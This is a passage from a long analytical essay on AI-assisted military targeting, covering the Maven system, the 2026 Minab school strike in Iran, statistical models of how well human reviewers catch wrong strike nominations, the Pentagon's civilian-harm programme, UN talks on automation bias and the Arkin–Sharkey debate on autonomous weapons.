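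To separate the two, researchers would need a list of which strikes used Maven, so that they could compare strikes with and without it under the same rules. The Pentagon rarely discloses this, and the investigation acknowledges that establishing AI's role in enough cases to draw significant conclusions is "nigh impossible". Even a complete list for Somalia might contain too few strikes. To have a good chance of detecting a fall from 20 to 15 per cent, researchers would need roughly 900 strikes in each group, and there were only 153 in total in the two years after Maven arrived.

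Individual cases present the same problem. In April 2018 a US drone strike near the town of El Buur killed a woman named Luul and her young daughter Mariam. A Pentagon investigation acknowledged that a woman and a child had died but found that those responsible had followed standard procedures, according to Pulitzer Center (2023). If that finding is right, a reviewer who followed the procedures more closely would not have saved them, because the procedures permitted the attack. Whether Maven played any part in the strike is not public.

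Airwars and The Independent asked the US military about its strike of 2 February 2024 that killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi. A military spokesperson told Airwars there was "no indication that AI was used at any point in the targeting process". That statement is weaker evidence than a log showing which tools the staff had opened, and outsiders have no such log to consult.

Palantir told Airwars and The Intercept that Maven's "superior technology" was critical to protecting civilians in war. Its reply, as Bot Mutiny quotes it, contains no casualty figures.

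### A vehicle that people had missed

Maven's part in one earlier attack became public only in 2026, through Manson's book. In October 2019 US special forces raided the compound of Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State, near the Syrian village of Barisha. Most of the surveillance covered the compound. About 300 metres away, a farm worker called Barakat was on his way home from an olive press with two friends. According to Shabibi, Maven detected their vehicle, which people had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. Helicopter fire killed both friends, tore off Barakat's right arm and partly disabled his left hand.

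The US military rejected Barakat's claim. It opened a second review after an investigation by the US public broadcaster NPR but never released the results, so the strike officially remains valid. If Barakat's account is true, people misidentified the target. The software had correctly detected a vehicle, and someone then had to decide, during a dangerous raid and probably within minutes, whether it was a threat.

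Even so, the software probably made a difference. If nobody had noticed the men, they would most likely have driven home. Better detection gives reviewers more objects to judge and so more chances to be wrong. For example, suppose 20 civilian vehicles pass near a series of raids, analysts notice ten of them, and commanders mistake one in ten of those for an enemy. The result is one wrongful strike. If software finds all 20 and the commanders are just as careful, the result is two. The software would also find more vehicles carrying fighters, which is why a force under threat would want it.

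A commander who knew the alert meant only "vehicle" might have asked for a closer look before firing. But an alert during a raid can easily seem like a warning. No public source describes how the detection appeared on the screen or what the commander heard about it.

### The school in Minab

At about 10:45 a.m. on 28 February 2026, the first day of the war with Iran, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, a city in southern Iran, while classes were in session. Officials from the Pentagon's internal investigation told Bloomberg News that two US Tomahawk cruise missiles struck the building, according to Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*.

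Published death tolls for the Minab school strike range from about 150 to 175. In March The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported at least 175 dead, and Air Force Times gives at least 168, citing UN and Iranian officials. Minab's prosecutor announced a final toll of 156 in early April. DeCamp (2026), in *Pentagon Plans To Withhold Report on Minab School Massacre Past Midterms*, lists these dead as 120 pupils, 26 teachers, seven parents, a school bus driver, a technician from a nearby clinic and the unborn child of one of the teachers. Drop Site News, whose reporters interviewed parents, teachers and rescue workers, also gives at least 156 dead, 120 of them children, according to WBOI's *New report details airstrike on Iranian school* (2026). Bloomberg counts 123 children.

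The figure of 156 is probably the most reliable, because it is itemised and Iranian officials had little reason to settle on a number lower than those already circulating. But it comes from one side in the war, and Drop Site may have based its total on the same official list.

The school was less than 100 yards from a naval base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), a branch of Iran's armed forces. It had once been inside the base's perimeter, but satellite images analysed by Amnesty International show that a wall went up between them sometime between 2013 and 2016. Later images show separate entrances, a playground and sports markings. The school had its own website and was active on social media.

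US databases still listed the site as an IRGC facility. Central Command officers created the strike coordinates using outdated data from the Defense Intelligence Agency, according to a preliminary finding that The New York Times reported in March and Futurism quotes. This case is almost identical to that of the workshop that had become a clinic.

In 2019, about seven years before the strike, an intelligence analyst recorded changes at the site that were evidence of the error, but in a system that was not connected to the main targeting database. The people who approved the target apparently never saw the record. Before the bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, too, people outside the approval process had information that the reviewers lacked.

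Bloomberg's later account of the full investigation adds three causes. The administration had ordered an overwhelming first assault, which left less time to finalise targets. The Pentagon had cut the staff who worked on protecting civilians. And some Central Command personnel relied too heavily on AI, especially the Maven Smart System, expecting it to flag old or inconsistent intelligence. Bloomberg's sources were officials who spoke anonymously about a report that the Pentagon has not released, so outsiders cannot check how much weight the investigators gave to each cause.

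### Human error and the speed of the first day

In March, Semafor's sources said that people, not AI, were to blame, and a good deal of evidence supports them. People let the record go out of date, built a system in which the analyst's note could not correct it, and approved the strike. Image specialists could have compared new satellite pictures with old ones, but military experts told Semafor it was unclear whether anyone had asked for that. Without the comparison, reviewers with an outdated file would have had little reason to doubt that the place was military.

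Palantir similarly told Bloomberg that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies", and that there was no evidence its software was at fault.

That reply makes the reported over-reliance on Maven look worse. Some of the staff expected the software to catch stale records, while the company says that finding such faults was not its responsibility. In that case nobody was reliably checking for them, which makes errors of omission more likely, and the West Point experiment did not measure those errors. People were at fault here, but part of their mistake was misunderstanding what the software did.

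Critics of the Pentagon's account also point to the pace of the strikes. US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, or one every 86 seconds, which is too little time to research a building's history. However, planners had chosen many of the targets long before. US officials had been developing targets in Iran for several years, according to Newswav's *Old intelligence and AI?*, so the time to review them was before the war. That period had its own pressures, because in the weeks before the attack planners reportedly added hundreds of new locations to lists that already came with large amounts of intelligence, some of it several years old.

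If comparing a target's record with a recent image and a public map takes an hour, 25 analysts could check 1,000 targets in one working week. The real task might take several times as long, and trained analysts are scarce. But the United States chose the date of the attack and the size of the first wave. It could have struck 500 targets on the first day, or started with those whose records someone had recently checked. The speed of the attack left too little time for verification mainly because commanders and political leaders had decided to strike so many targets at once, a decision that software made feasible.

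Claude reportedly suggested about 1,000 targets that day, and US forces struck more than 1,000. If these were the same targets, the reviewers would have rejected almost nothing, but no published account establishes that they were, or that Claude suggested the school. On 12 March, more than 120 House Democrats asked the Pentagon whether anyone had used AI, including Maven, to identify the school as a target. Central Command had declined to comment on AI's role, citing the investigation.

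People working without AI might well have struck the school too. They would have consulted the same database, and a building listed as part of an IRGC naval base would be an obvious target in any war with Iran. The stronger argument against the software is that it let the force prepare and strike more targets than its staff could check.

Software might also have prevented this strike. A source told Bloomberg that after the attack Palantir built tools to re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies that human reviewers may have missed. The warning signs at Minab suit such a tool, since a computer can quickly find a record that nobody has updated for ten years or a website for a school at the same address. The tool would still need access to that information, and a person would need time to act on the warning. No results from the new tools appear to be public.

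We have no error rate for the rest of the war to compare with. US forces struck more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days, an average of about 340 a day, according to White House figures in the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*. The White House called all of them legitimate military targets, while journalists reported visible destruction of civilian facilities. Unlike the Somalia campaign, this war had enough strikes for a proper statistical test, but the test would be possible only if the Pentagon recorded how its staff used AI for each strike and investigated the results on the ground.

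### Official findings by late November 2026

Trump said on 7 March, without giving evidence, that Iran had carried out the strike. The next day, according to ProPublica, the research group Bellingcat said it had authenticated a video of a Tomahawk missile hitting the area beside the school. Some Pentagon personnel had reportedly known within hours that the strike was American. The preliminary inquiry also concluded in March that it was American, but the administration had not publicly accepted responsibility by October.

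Officials have mostly answered by denying intent. "We never target civilians", Hegseth told *60 Minutes* in March, and a White House spokeswoman used nearly the same words, according to Michigan Public (2026). The denial could be true and the strike still wrongful, because according to every leaked account the planners believed the building was military.

A UN-backed fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States committed the war crime of launching indiscriminate attacks in Minab and in Lamerd, where a separate strike killed 22 people. The finding is not binding. It concerns whether the attacks were lawful and does not establish how the school came to be on a target list.

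Congress has pressed for the Pentagon's own report since the summer. In June, senators tried to block Hegseth's travel funds until he handed it over (ABC News, *Senators seek to block Hegseth travel funds until Pentagon releases report*, 2026). In July, lawmakers demanded the findings again (Stewart and Ali, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*, 2026). The military had meanwhile delayed an intelligence review connected with the school strike, according to a CNN report cited in The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*.

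In October, officials told Bloomberg that the investigation had been nearly complete for several months. Hegseth's advisers had told Pentagon staff that they would not release the report before the midterm elections on 3 November (The Straits Times, *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*). Asked on 20 October what he would say to the families, Hegseth replied that the investigation was still going on and that "when it's time to release it, we will" (transcribed in Rupar, 2026). On 22 November, the Pentagon had still not named the causes of the strike, according to the Russian news site 72news.ru's account of reporting by The Atlantic (*Хуситы атаковали нефтеперерабатывающий завод в Саудовской Аравии*, 2026).

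The House Armed Services Committee has added a provision to its annual defence bill that would require the Pentagon to give the committee the final report within 30 days of completing it. Congressional negotiators were still working on the text in October. As drafted, the 30 days would not start while the Pentagon describes the investigation as ongoing.

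## When does a reviewer reduce wrongful strikes, and by how much?

No armed force has published a log of the nominations its reviewers reject, so outsiders cannot measure what human approval achieved in Gaza, Somalia or Iran. With only four quantities, they can still calculate how good a reviewer would have to be and which changes would prevent the most wrongful strikes.

### Wrong nominations in, wrongful strikes out

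Suppose an armed force receives *n* nominations, and a share *w* of them is wrong. The reviewer rejects a share *c* of the wrong nominations (the catch rate) and a share *r* of the valid ones (the false-rejection rate). The force attacks everything the reviewer approves. It therefore makes *n*·*w*·(1 − *c*) wrongful strikes and *n*·(1 − *w*)·(1 − *r*) strikes on valid targets. Dividing the wrongful strikes by the total gives their share of all strikes:

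*w*(1 − *c*) / [*w*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *w*)(1 − *r*)]

The number of nominations cancels out, so a force can nominate ten times as many targets and report the same error rate.

In a hypothetical example, 100 of 1,000 nominations are wrong, and a reviewer rejects half of the wrong ones and a tenth of the valid ones. The reviewer stops 50 wrong nominations and 90 valid ones. The force makes 860 strikes, of which 50 (5.8 per cent) are wrongful. Without the reviewer, it would have made 1,000 strikes, of which 100 (10 per cent) would have been wrongful. The force forgoes 1.8 valid strikes for each wrongful strike the reviewer prevents.

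Review multiplies the odds that a strike is wrongful by (1 − *c*)/(1 − *r*), so it lowers the error rate only if the catch rate *c* is higher than the false-rejection rate *r*. A reviewer who tossed a coin over every nomination would also prevent 50 wrongful strikes, but only by halving the number of strikes. The reviewer would reject 450 valid targets too, and the error rate would still be 10 per cent.

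### A lower rate and a higher number

In a slower process where people find the targets themselves, they make 100 strikes, of which eight (8 per cent) are wrongful. With the software and its reviewer, the error rate is lower, at 5.8 per cent, but about 50 of the 860 strikes are wrongful, more than six times as many. An official who says targeting has become more accurate and a critic who says more people are dying by mistake could both be right.

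The number of wrongful strikes would stay at eight if the reviewer caught 92 per cent of the wrong nominations, or if the software were wrong only 1.6 per cent of the time and the reviewer still caught half.

Whether the rate or the number of wrongful strikes matters more depends on what the force would have done about the additional targets without the software. If it would have attacked them anyway, the slower process would have needed about 880 strikes to hit the same 810 valid targets, and 70 of those strikes would have been wrongful, so the software and its reviewer prevented 20 wrongful strikes. If the force would have left most of those targets alone, the software led to 42 additional wrongful strikes and 718 additional valid ones. The additional wrongful strikes are harder to defend if the extra targets matter little. In Gaza, officers reportedly lowered the threshold for nominating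 people as targets when targets ran short, which would tend to add less important targets and more mistaken ones.

### Errors that the reviewer shares

So far the example assumes that the reviewer has the same chance of catching every error. Suppose instead that 40 of the 100 wrong nominations come from an outdated record that the reviewer also trusts, as at the school in Minab. The reviewer catches none of these and half of the other 60, so 70 wrongful strikes remain. The catch rate falls from 50 to 30 per cent, although the reviewer is just as careful. Even a reviewer who caught all of the other 60 errors would leave 40 wrongful strikes.

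A second reviewer with the same record would reduce wrongful strikes only to 55, and would reject another 81 valid targets. An outside source, such as a recent photograph, a public map or someone who has visited the building, could reduce them much further. If the source contradicted 80 per cent of the wrong nominations, whatever caused them, and failed to confirm 10 per cent of the valid ones, using it after the first reviewer would leave 14 wrongful strikes.

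| Arrangement | Wrongful strikes | All strikes | Share wrongful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software, no reviewer | 100 | 1,000 | 10% |
| One reviewer, no shared errors | 50 | 860 | 5.8% |
| One reviewer, 40 shared errors | 70 | 880 | 8.0% |
| Two reviewers, 40 shared errors | 55 | 784 | 7.0% |
| One reviewer and an outside source | 14 | 743 | 1.9% |
| Slower process without software | 8 | 100 | 8% |

Nobody seems to have published how often a second source contradicts a wrong nomination, so the last improvement could be much smaller in practice. The evidence for that improvement comes mostly from individual cases, such as the five reviews before the Belgrade bombing that all relied on the same work. It is also hard to establish that two sources are independent, because two intelligence reports may repeat what one informant said, and a new database entry may copy an old one. A reviewer would need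 to know where each source got its information and when somebody last observed the site.

Some targets need this check more than others. *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), from the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), distinguishes objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and warships, from those that become targets through their use, location or purpose. Its example of the second kind is a civilian bus that carries soldiers for a time but returns to civilian use before the strike. The ICRC wants to restrict autonomous weapons to objects that are military by nature. The same distinction could help reviewers of nominations, because evidence about a building's use goes out of date in a way that evidence about a tank does not. If time is short, reviewers could spend most of it on buildings.

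### Twenty minutes for each target

Reviewing 1,000 nominations for 20 minutes each takes 333 person-hours, or about 42 eight-hour shifts. One Israeli officer said he spent 20 seconds on each nomination. At that rate, one person could review all 1,000 in under six hours.

That is a lot of work for a small staff but not for a large armed force. Kahn and colleagues cite research on the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps, which used Maven with 20 people and performed about as well as a targeting cell of more than 2,000 in the 2003 Iraq war. If those 20 people also had to review 1,000 nominations for 20 minutes each, each person would spend nearly 17 hours on it. Adding 42 reviewers for the day would bring the staff to 62, about 3 per cent of the size of the 2003 cell.

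At a congressional hearing on 16 September 2026, critics warned that AI targeting may move faster than people can authenticate it, Oliverio reported. This becomes more likely if a force nominates targets faster without adding reviewers, because each reviewer then has less time per target.

A minimum review time would limit the number of strikes even if it did not improve anyone's judgement. Ten reviewers who each work eight hours and must spend 20 minutes on each nomination can review 240 a day. With the original error and catch rates and no shared errors, there would be 12 wrongful strikes that day, compared with 50 if the force reviewed all 1,000 nominations. Valid strikes would fall in the same proportion.

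There is less reason to expect extra minutes alone to raise the catch rate. The analysts in Kabul watched the wrong car for eight hours, and the New York Times found misidentification just as often in planned strikes as in hurried ones. A reviewer can also decide to approve a target after ten seconds and then wait for the required time to pass. A rule would probably achieve more if it required specific work, such as recording when someone last saw the site and how the analyst found its coordinates.

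### Rare errors

As the software improves, a reviewer's doubts become a less reliable sign of error. Suppose she doubts half of the wrong nominations and a tenth of the valid ones. If 10 per cent of 1,000 nominations are wrong, she has 140 doubts, of which 50 (36 per cent) are justified. If only 1 per cent are wrong, she has about 104 doubts, of which five are justified. If she then objects whenever she has a doubt, she will be mistaken about 19 times out of 20. Her colleagues may stop taking her seriously, and she may well stop objecting.

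We can use signal detection theory, the standard mathematics for such decisions, to estimate how much a reviewer's caution towards the force's wishes would reduce the share of wrong nominations she catches. Assume that her suspicion of valid nominations follows a bell curve, and that her suspicion of wrong ones follows another of the same width but with a higher average. If she catches half of the wrong nominations and rejects a tenth of the valid ones, the averages are 1.28 standard deviations apart. If she then raises her threshold for objecting until she rejects only 1 per cent of the valid ones, she catches only about 15 per cent of the wrong ones, even though she can tell the two kinds apart as well as before.

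Part of this change is reasonable, since a vague doubt about a very accurate system is usually mistaken. People also seem to pay less attention when a system is consistently accurate, as the review by Lyell and Coiera suggests.

Better software would still reduce wrongful strikes in this example. With ten wrong nominations instead of 100, and a reviewer who catches 15 per cent of them, between eight and nine wrongful strikes remain, compared with the original 50. The gain disappears if the force responds by nominating ten times as many targets, because it would then have 100 wrong nominations in 10,000, and the reviewer would miss 85 of them.

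### An answer before the label, and freedom to refuse

One way to keep a reviewer's judgement independent is to ask them what an image shows before revealing the software's identification. The West Point cadets all worked in this order, so their results can't show how much it helps. It is easier to estimate how often an independent reviewer would wrongly disagree with the software. If a reviewer identified 77 per cent of objects correctly, as the cadets did in practice, and made mistakes independently of the software, they would disagree with 284 of the 1,000 nominations. The software would be wrong in 77 of these cases and the reviewer in 207.

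It would be a mistake to accept either the reviewer's answer or the software's automatically when they disagree. Always accepting the reviewer's would reject 207 valid targets, and always accepting the software's would make the review pointless. If a third person carefully checked all 284 disagreements, the force could in principle catch 77 of the 100 wrong nominations. It would catch far fewer if most of the errors were about how a building is used.

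Freedom to refuse affects a reviewer's threshold for approving a strike. Kahn and colleagues point to psychological research in which people blamed harmful inaction less than equally harmful action. That should make reviewers more willing to refuse, since refusing means no attack takes place. But approving may feel like doing nothing when it takes one click and refusing takes a written explanation. A force could reverse this by requiring written explanations for approvals instead of refusals, and by suspending the attack while anyone has an unanswered question about the target's identity.

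The evidence that freedom to refuse prevents wrongful strikes is mostly anecdotal. The officer who called off F-15s over Iraq in 1994 had authority over the pilots, and his superior backed him when they complained. By contrast, a former legal adviser said some Israeli reviewers may have been afraid to contradict the machine. Reviewers who refuse more often may also reject more valid targets. If the false-rejection rate in the example rose from 10 to 30 per cent, the force would hit 630 valid targets instead of 810, and its commanders would have a strong incentive to find a more compliant reviewer.

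### Planted errors and protected emblems

A force could measure its reviewers' catch rate by putting false nominations in the queue and counting how many they reject. Airports test screeners in a similar way, by inserting pictures of weapons into X-ray images of luggage. If 20 of a day's nominations were fakes and reviewers rejected ten, the true catch rate would probably lie between 27 and 73 per cent. After a month at that pace, there would be 600 fakes and the margin of error would be about 4 percentage points. Reviewers would also see errors more often and know that somebody was checking their work, which might keep them alert.

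The fake targets would need a separate safeguard so that nobody could attack one. They would also have to resemble real errors, or the measured catch rate would be too high. A photograph of an obvious hospital tests only whether reviewers are paying attention. A test for outdated records has to include a plausible old record and some way for a diligent reviewer to discover that it is old. No armed force appears to have published results from a test of this kind.

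Testing the software could reduce the share of its target nominations that are wrong. According to Just Security, the US Defense Department has no specific requirement that targeting algorithms recognise aid workers. Just Security proposes pass/fail tests for the red cross, red crescent and red crystal, which the software would fail if it recommended a strike where one of these emblems was present. Before deployment, commanders would also have to certify that testers had validated the system for local aid workers and civilian conditions.

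If software passed 300 varied tests without a failure, testers could be 95 per cent confident that it would fail on fewer than 1 per cent of similar images. That confidence would not extend to different viewing conditions, because an emblem that is clear in daylight may be invisible in infrared, as it was to the gunship crew at Kunduz. Many protected places carry no emblem, and aid organisations use many logos of their own. In April 2024 Israeli forces struck a visibly marked convoy of the charity World Central Kitchen. Just Security acknowledges that fighters may misuse emblems and that recognising them would not end civilian harm. The tests are still worth having because they are cheap and would catch errors that are very hard to excuse, but nobody has shown how many wrongful strikes they would prevent.

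### Software that checks people's nominations

The roles can also be reversed, so that people nominate targets and software searches for reasons to doubt them. Palantir reportedly built such tools after the strike on Minab.

Suppose 40 of 1,000 human nominations depend on outdated records, and the software flags 32 of them along with 48 of the other 960. Analysts who spend an hour on each flag need 80 hours, compared with 1,000 hours to check every nomination. If they resolve every flag correctly, only eight of the 40 errors remain. Two in five flags would be correct, which is probably often enough to keep analysts interested.

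Unlike software that proposes targets, software that can only put a nomination on hold cannot add a wrong target to the list. It can still do harm if people stop checking for themselves. If analysts who would have found 16 of the 40 outdated records relied instead on a poor program that finds eight, the number of remaining errors would rise from 24 to 32. Some US staff reportedly made this mistake before Minab, when they expected Maven to flag old intelligence. A force could guard against it by having people examine a random sample of the nominations that the software did not flag.

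The case for using AI to check targets that people nominate is good in principle, because their nominations contain errors that a computer could find quickly, but there is no experimental evidence yet. An army could start by running the software on old target folders, including those behind known mistakes, and counting how many of the mistakes it would have flagged and how many valid targets it would have delayed.

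### Is review a formality by design?

All these measures assume that an armed force wants its reviewers to find errors. Critics can reply that it wants them for other reasons, so that officials can say that people make the decisions and have someone to blame when a strike goes wrong. If the force also rewards speed, a reviewer who rarely objects suits it, and better training would not change that.

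The check for a male voice in Gaza, which officers said the military had authorised, could not catch a man listed by mistake, however conscientious the reviewer was. Kahn and colleagues attribute automation bias mainly to human error, except when procedures tell operators to implement recommendations without critical thinking. In that case the fault lies with whoever wrote the procedure.

A low rejection rate does not prove that review is a formality. Reviewers reject a share *w*·*c* + (1 − *w*)·*r* of all nominations, where *w* is the share of nominations that are wrong, *c* is the share of wrong nominations they reject, and *r* is the share of correct nominations they reject. If they reject 1 per cent, they may have caught every error in a queue where 1 per cent of nominations were wrong, or they may have rejected targets at random. Planting known errors in the queue and counting how many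 the reviewers reject would distinguish between these cases.

The best reply to the critics is that armed forces have their own reasons to avoid wrong targets. US commanders and staff have warned that misidentification wastes munitions and takes people away from their normal duties to deal with the consequences. A formal requirement for review also lets lawyers, legislators and officers demand more time or better evidence for an existing reviewer, which is easier than creating the post after a disaster. This reply is weaker where bombs are cheap and commanders expect few consequences. The critics are therefore right about only some arrangements, and one can tell which by looking at what the rules allow reviewers to examine and what happens to reviewers who refuse to approve a strike.

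### The Pentagon's civilian-harm programme

The Pentagon's Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response Action Plan, published in August 2022, included several of these measures. It had 11 objectives and 133 actions, due by the end of the 2025 fiscal year. One measure was "red teaming", in which an independent group challenges a plan's assumptions, partly to avoid misidentifying targets. The plan also called for a common vocabulary for expressing uncertainty in intelligence. That would have been useful before the Belgrade bombing, when reviewers mistook an estimated position for an established one.

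The DoD Inspector General (2026), the Pentagon's internal watchdog, reported in an evaluation dated 13 May that the department made progress at first, mostly completing seven objectives and partly completing the other four by February 2025. It had set up a Civilian Protection Center of Excellence to advise commands, and the Army had restarted red-team training. The Joint Special Operations Command had developed training on cognitive bias and added it to mission rehearsals.

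In February 2025 the acting head of policy and the Army secretary each proposed closing the centre or cutting it heavily. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had announced no formal decision by April 2026, but much of the programme had already stopped. The steering committee had not met since December 2024. The Army halted its work, including funding for red-team instructors and a database of civilian-harm incidents that was due to open in October 2025. One command said that by March 2025 it had largely given up its staff and functions for this work. By the end of the fiscal year, the department had completed none of the 11 objectives.

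The DoD Inspector General found that slow hiring, as well as the cuts, had delayed the work, and that the steering committee did not assign offices to lead the actions until December 2024, more than two years after the plan began. The Joint Staff disputed several of these conclusions and said that one objective had been complete by then.

Federal law still requires the Pentagon to have a policy on civilian casualties and to run the centre. The inspector general warned that the department "may not comply" with its own policy, and recommended that the Joint Staff give commands sample materials, such as training against cognitive bias and rules for positively identifying targets. The Joint Staff partly agreed and said it already shared such material. The Pentagon's policy chief did not agree that the department needed a plan for complying with the law. The inspector general listed the recommendations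 as unresolved.

At a House hearing two days later, Representative Adam Smith, the senior Democrat on the Armed Services Committee, told Army leaders that they were breaking the law. *Congress clashes with Pentagon over civilian harm reduction program* (Military Times, 2026) reports that Army Secretary Dan Driscoll suggested restructuring had caused some of the disruption. The former chief of harm assessments at the centre called the evaluation a "whitewash" that played down the damage, according to The Intercept (2026). Just Security notes that the inspector general's office began the evaluation on its own initiative in late 2024, but the new inspector general's earlier links to the Trump administration have raised doubts about its independence. If those doubts are justified, the evaluation is more likely to understate the cuts than exaggerate them.

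*Hegseth's War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments* (Turse, 2026) reports that the Pentagon cut key staff, scrapped a records database and developed an AI assistant to speed up assessments. Faster assessments could be valuable if people verify them, but without good records, staff can do little to learn from past mistakes or use them to improve the software. *Senior officers advised Hegseth to keep civilian-protection program. He axed it anyway* (Rose and Allam, 2026) reports that senior officers had advised Hegseth to keep the programme, and that the reaction to civilian deaths since he cut it may lead to its partial restoration.

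The inspector general assessed whether the Pentagon had carried out its plan, but did not assess whether the plan prevented wrongful strikes. The deaths in Yemen and Minab came after the cuts began, but this does not prove that a fully staffed programme would have prevented them. Such a programme would at least have given commands more people to question a target and a better record for calculating error rates.

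### Automation bias in the UN weapons talks

States have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN treaty that restricts particular arms. In May 2025, their group of experts' draft of a possible international instrument called for measures to "detect, correct or mitigate" automation bias as much as possible, as Kahn and colleagues quote it. By December, the *Rolling text* (GGE on LAWS, 2025) had changed this wording to "prevent and mitigate".

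The new wording is stricter in one way, since a state could have satisfied the old version by mitigating the bias without correcting it. But it no longer mentions detection, and a force that does not test its reviewers has little idea whether its other measures work. The clause was also only a recommendation, because the draft says that states "should" take these measures in addition to their legal obligations. In *Box IV* (March 2026), the campaign group Stop Killer Robots asked states to delete the words that separate the measures from those obligations.

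A larger limitation is that the draft covers only weapons that can identify, select and engage a target without an operator's intervention. According to an automatic United Nations transcript, the chair explained on the last day of the September talks that coverage depends on a system's capability. An air defence battery with an automatic mode might therefore be covered even when its crew approves each shot. Decision-support systems such as Maven and Lavender seem to fall outside the definition, although the people who review their output are obviously at risk of automation bias.

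A separate political declaration on military AI, which nearly 60 countries had endorsed by October 2024, covers those reviewers better. Under its terms, which Kahn and colleagues quote, states should train the people who "use or approve the use of" military AI so that they understand its limits and can reduce the risk of automation bias. The declaration is not binding.

The UN draft went through further versions in June, July and early September 2026, according to a document list from UNODA, the UN's disarmament office. On 4 September, Human Rights Watch (2026) urged states to keep the references to preventing and mitigating bias. The experts adopted their final report by consensus that week, according to a UN transcript of remarks by the chair of a later meeting. It is not clear whether the final report kept the clause on automation bias.

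Human Rights Watch (2026) reported that Russia, the United States and some other states had insisted on weakening the text. The final report affirms that compliance with the law of armed conflict requires human judgement and control, but it no longer refers to predictability, reliability, explainability or traceability. Those cuts matter because reviewers cannot decide how far to trust a system without knowing how reliable it is. Türkiye put on record its view that the references to human judgement and control create no new legal standard.

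Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that in November the treaty's review conference gave the experts two more years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding. The experts could still restore, strengthen or drop any wording on automation bias. The ICRC regretted that the conference had not agreed to start negotiating a binding treaty straight away. In October, 163 states in a UN General Assembly committee had called for negotiations on an instrument.

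## Would autonomous weapons make fewer mistakes than people?

An armed force could also remove the human reviewer. Supporters of autonomous weapons argue that this might spare civilians, because people at war make mistakes when they are frightened, tired or angry. The best-known version of the argument comes from Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology whose research the US Army partly funded.

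### Arkin's argument

Arkin, in *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems* (2010), argues roughly as follows:

1. Wars will continue, and armies will use armed robots in them.
2. Soldiers often break the laws of war. In a 2006 US military survey of troops in Iraq, about 10 per cent said they had hit or kicked civilians or damaged property without need. Some 17 per cent agreed that troops should treat all noncombatants as insurgents.
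3. Much of this comes from fear, anger, exhaustion and the wish for revenge, which training has not removed. In the survey, angry soldiers were about twice as likely to mistreat civilians.
4. A robot has no such emotions. It also has no need to protect itself, so it can hold fire when an identification is uncertain.
5. Robots may eventually have better sensors than people and combine more information before firing.
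6. Robots could therefore come to obey the laws of war better than soldiers do, though never perfectly, and fewer civilians would die.

The fourth step matters most for mistaken strikes. A soldier at a checkpoint may have a few seconds to decide whether to fire on an approaching car, because it could contain a bomb. A robot could let the car come close, and if there was a bomb, the army would lose a machine rather than a soldier. Arkin adds that a robot need not interpret new information to fit what it already expects, as the crew of the Vincennes did.

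Arkin designed an "ethical governor" to make a robot obey the law. This software sits between the decision to attack and the weapon. Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012) describes two stages. The governor first checks whether the attack would break a rule, such as the ban on attacking noncombatants, and whether the robot's orders require the attack. If the attack passes both checks, the governor estimates the military effect and the likely harm to civilians, and allows the shot only if it calculates that the harm is acceptable.

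### Mistakes that a calm machine would still make

Much of Arkin's evidence concerns deliberate cruelty rather than wrongful strikes. A soldier who kicks a civilian usually knows the person is a civilian. Fear does cause some mistaken strikes. The pilot at Tarnak Farm thought he was under fire, and the team in Kabul was afraid of letting a second bomber through. But the officer who placed the Yugoslav directorate in the wrong building was working at a desk in Washington, and a machine that felt no fear would also have bombed the Chinese embassy if given the same coordinates.

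Several of the advantages that Arkin lists also don't require autonomy. A robot can take risks because nobody is aboard, but so can a drone that people fly by remote control. The drone crew that misread the convoy in Uruzgan was safe in Nevada. CNA found that drone attacks in Afghanistan harmed civilians more often than attacks by crewed aircraft did, which suggests that personal safety isn't enough to make people careful. An army can also give a human crew better sensors and combined data. Autonomy itself adds speed, independence from a radio link, and a final decision without human emotion.

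Designers can also build something like a fixed expectation into software. The Patriot computer that labelled a British jet as a missile was applying criteria that people had made too broad, and its lack of emotion could not have prevented the error.

### Sharkey, Human Rights Watch and the ICRC

*The evitability of autonomous robot warfare* (Sharkey, 2012) offers the most direct criticism. Noel Sharkey, then a professor of robotics at the University of Sheffield, argues that robots lack three things they would need to tell civilians from fighters. Their sensors can detect a human being but not much more. There is no definition of a civilian that a programmer could turn into code, because the 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions defines a civilian only as someone who is not a combatant. They also lack the common sense to interpret what is happening around them.

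His example is the Harpy, an Israeli weapon that circles over an area, detects radar signals and dives on any radar that is not in its database of friendly ones. It recognises radars very well, but cannot distinguish a radar on an anti-aircraft station from one on the roof of a school.

Sharkey also argues that the ethical governor leaves the hard task of identifying targets to other systems, which nobody had yet built. It has no sensors of its own and relies on those systems' labels, so it can't distinguish between "a granny in a wheelchair and a tank". If the recognition software labels an ambulance as a troop carrier, the governor will correctly apply the law for troop carriers and allow an attack on the ambulance.

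Parts of this criticism are outdated. Sharkey thought even limited visual discrimination in narrow settings might take up to fifty years, but he wrote just before neural networks greatly improved image recognition. He also suspected that human-level common sense might be beyond computation, which looks too strong now that AI models can describe a scene and discuss what the people in it are probably doing. His point about the Harpy has held up better because a radar on a school emits the same signal as a radar on an anti-aircraft station, and that problem depends on what the weapon can observe rather than how sophisticated its software is.

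Human Rights Watch focuses on intention, which attackers have to judge from people's behaviour when fighters wear no uniforms. It imagines a frightened mother running after two children who are playing with toy guns near a soldier. A person would probably understand the scene, but a machine in the soldier's place might register two armed individuals and someone charging at it. Human Rights Watch grants that Arkin's points about fear and rage "have some merit", but says that emotion is also one of civilians' best safeguards, because a soldier may feel compassion and not shoot.

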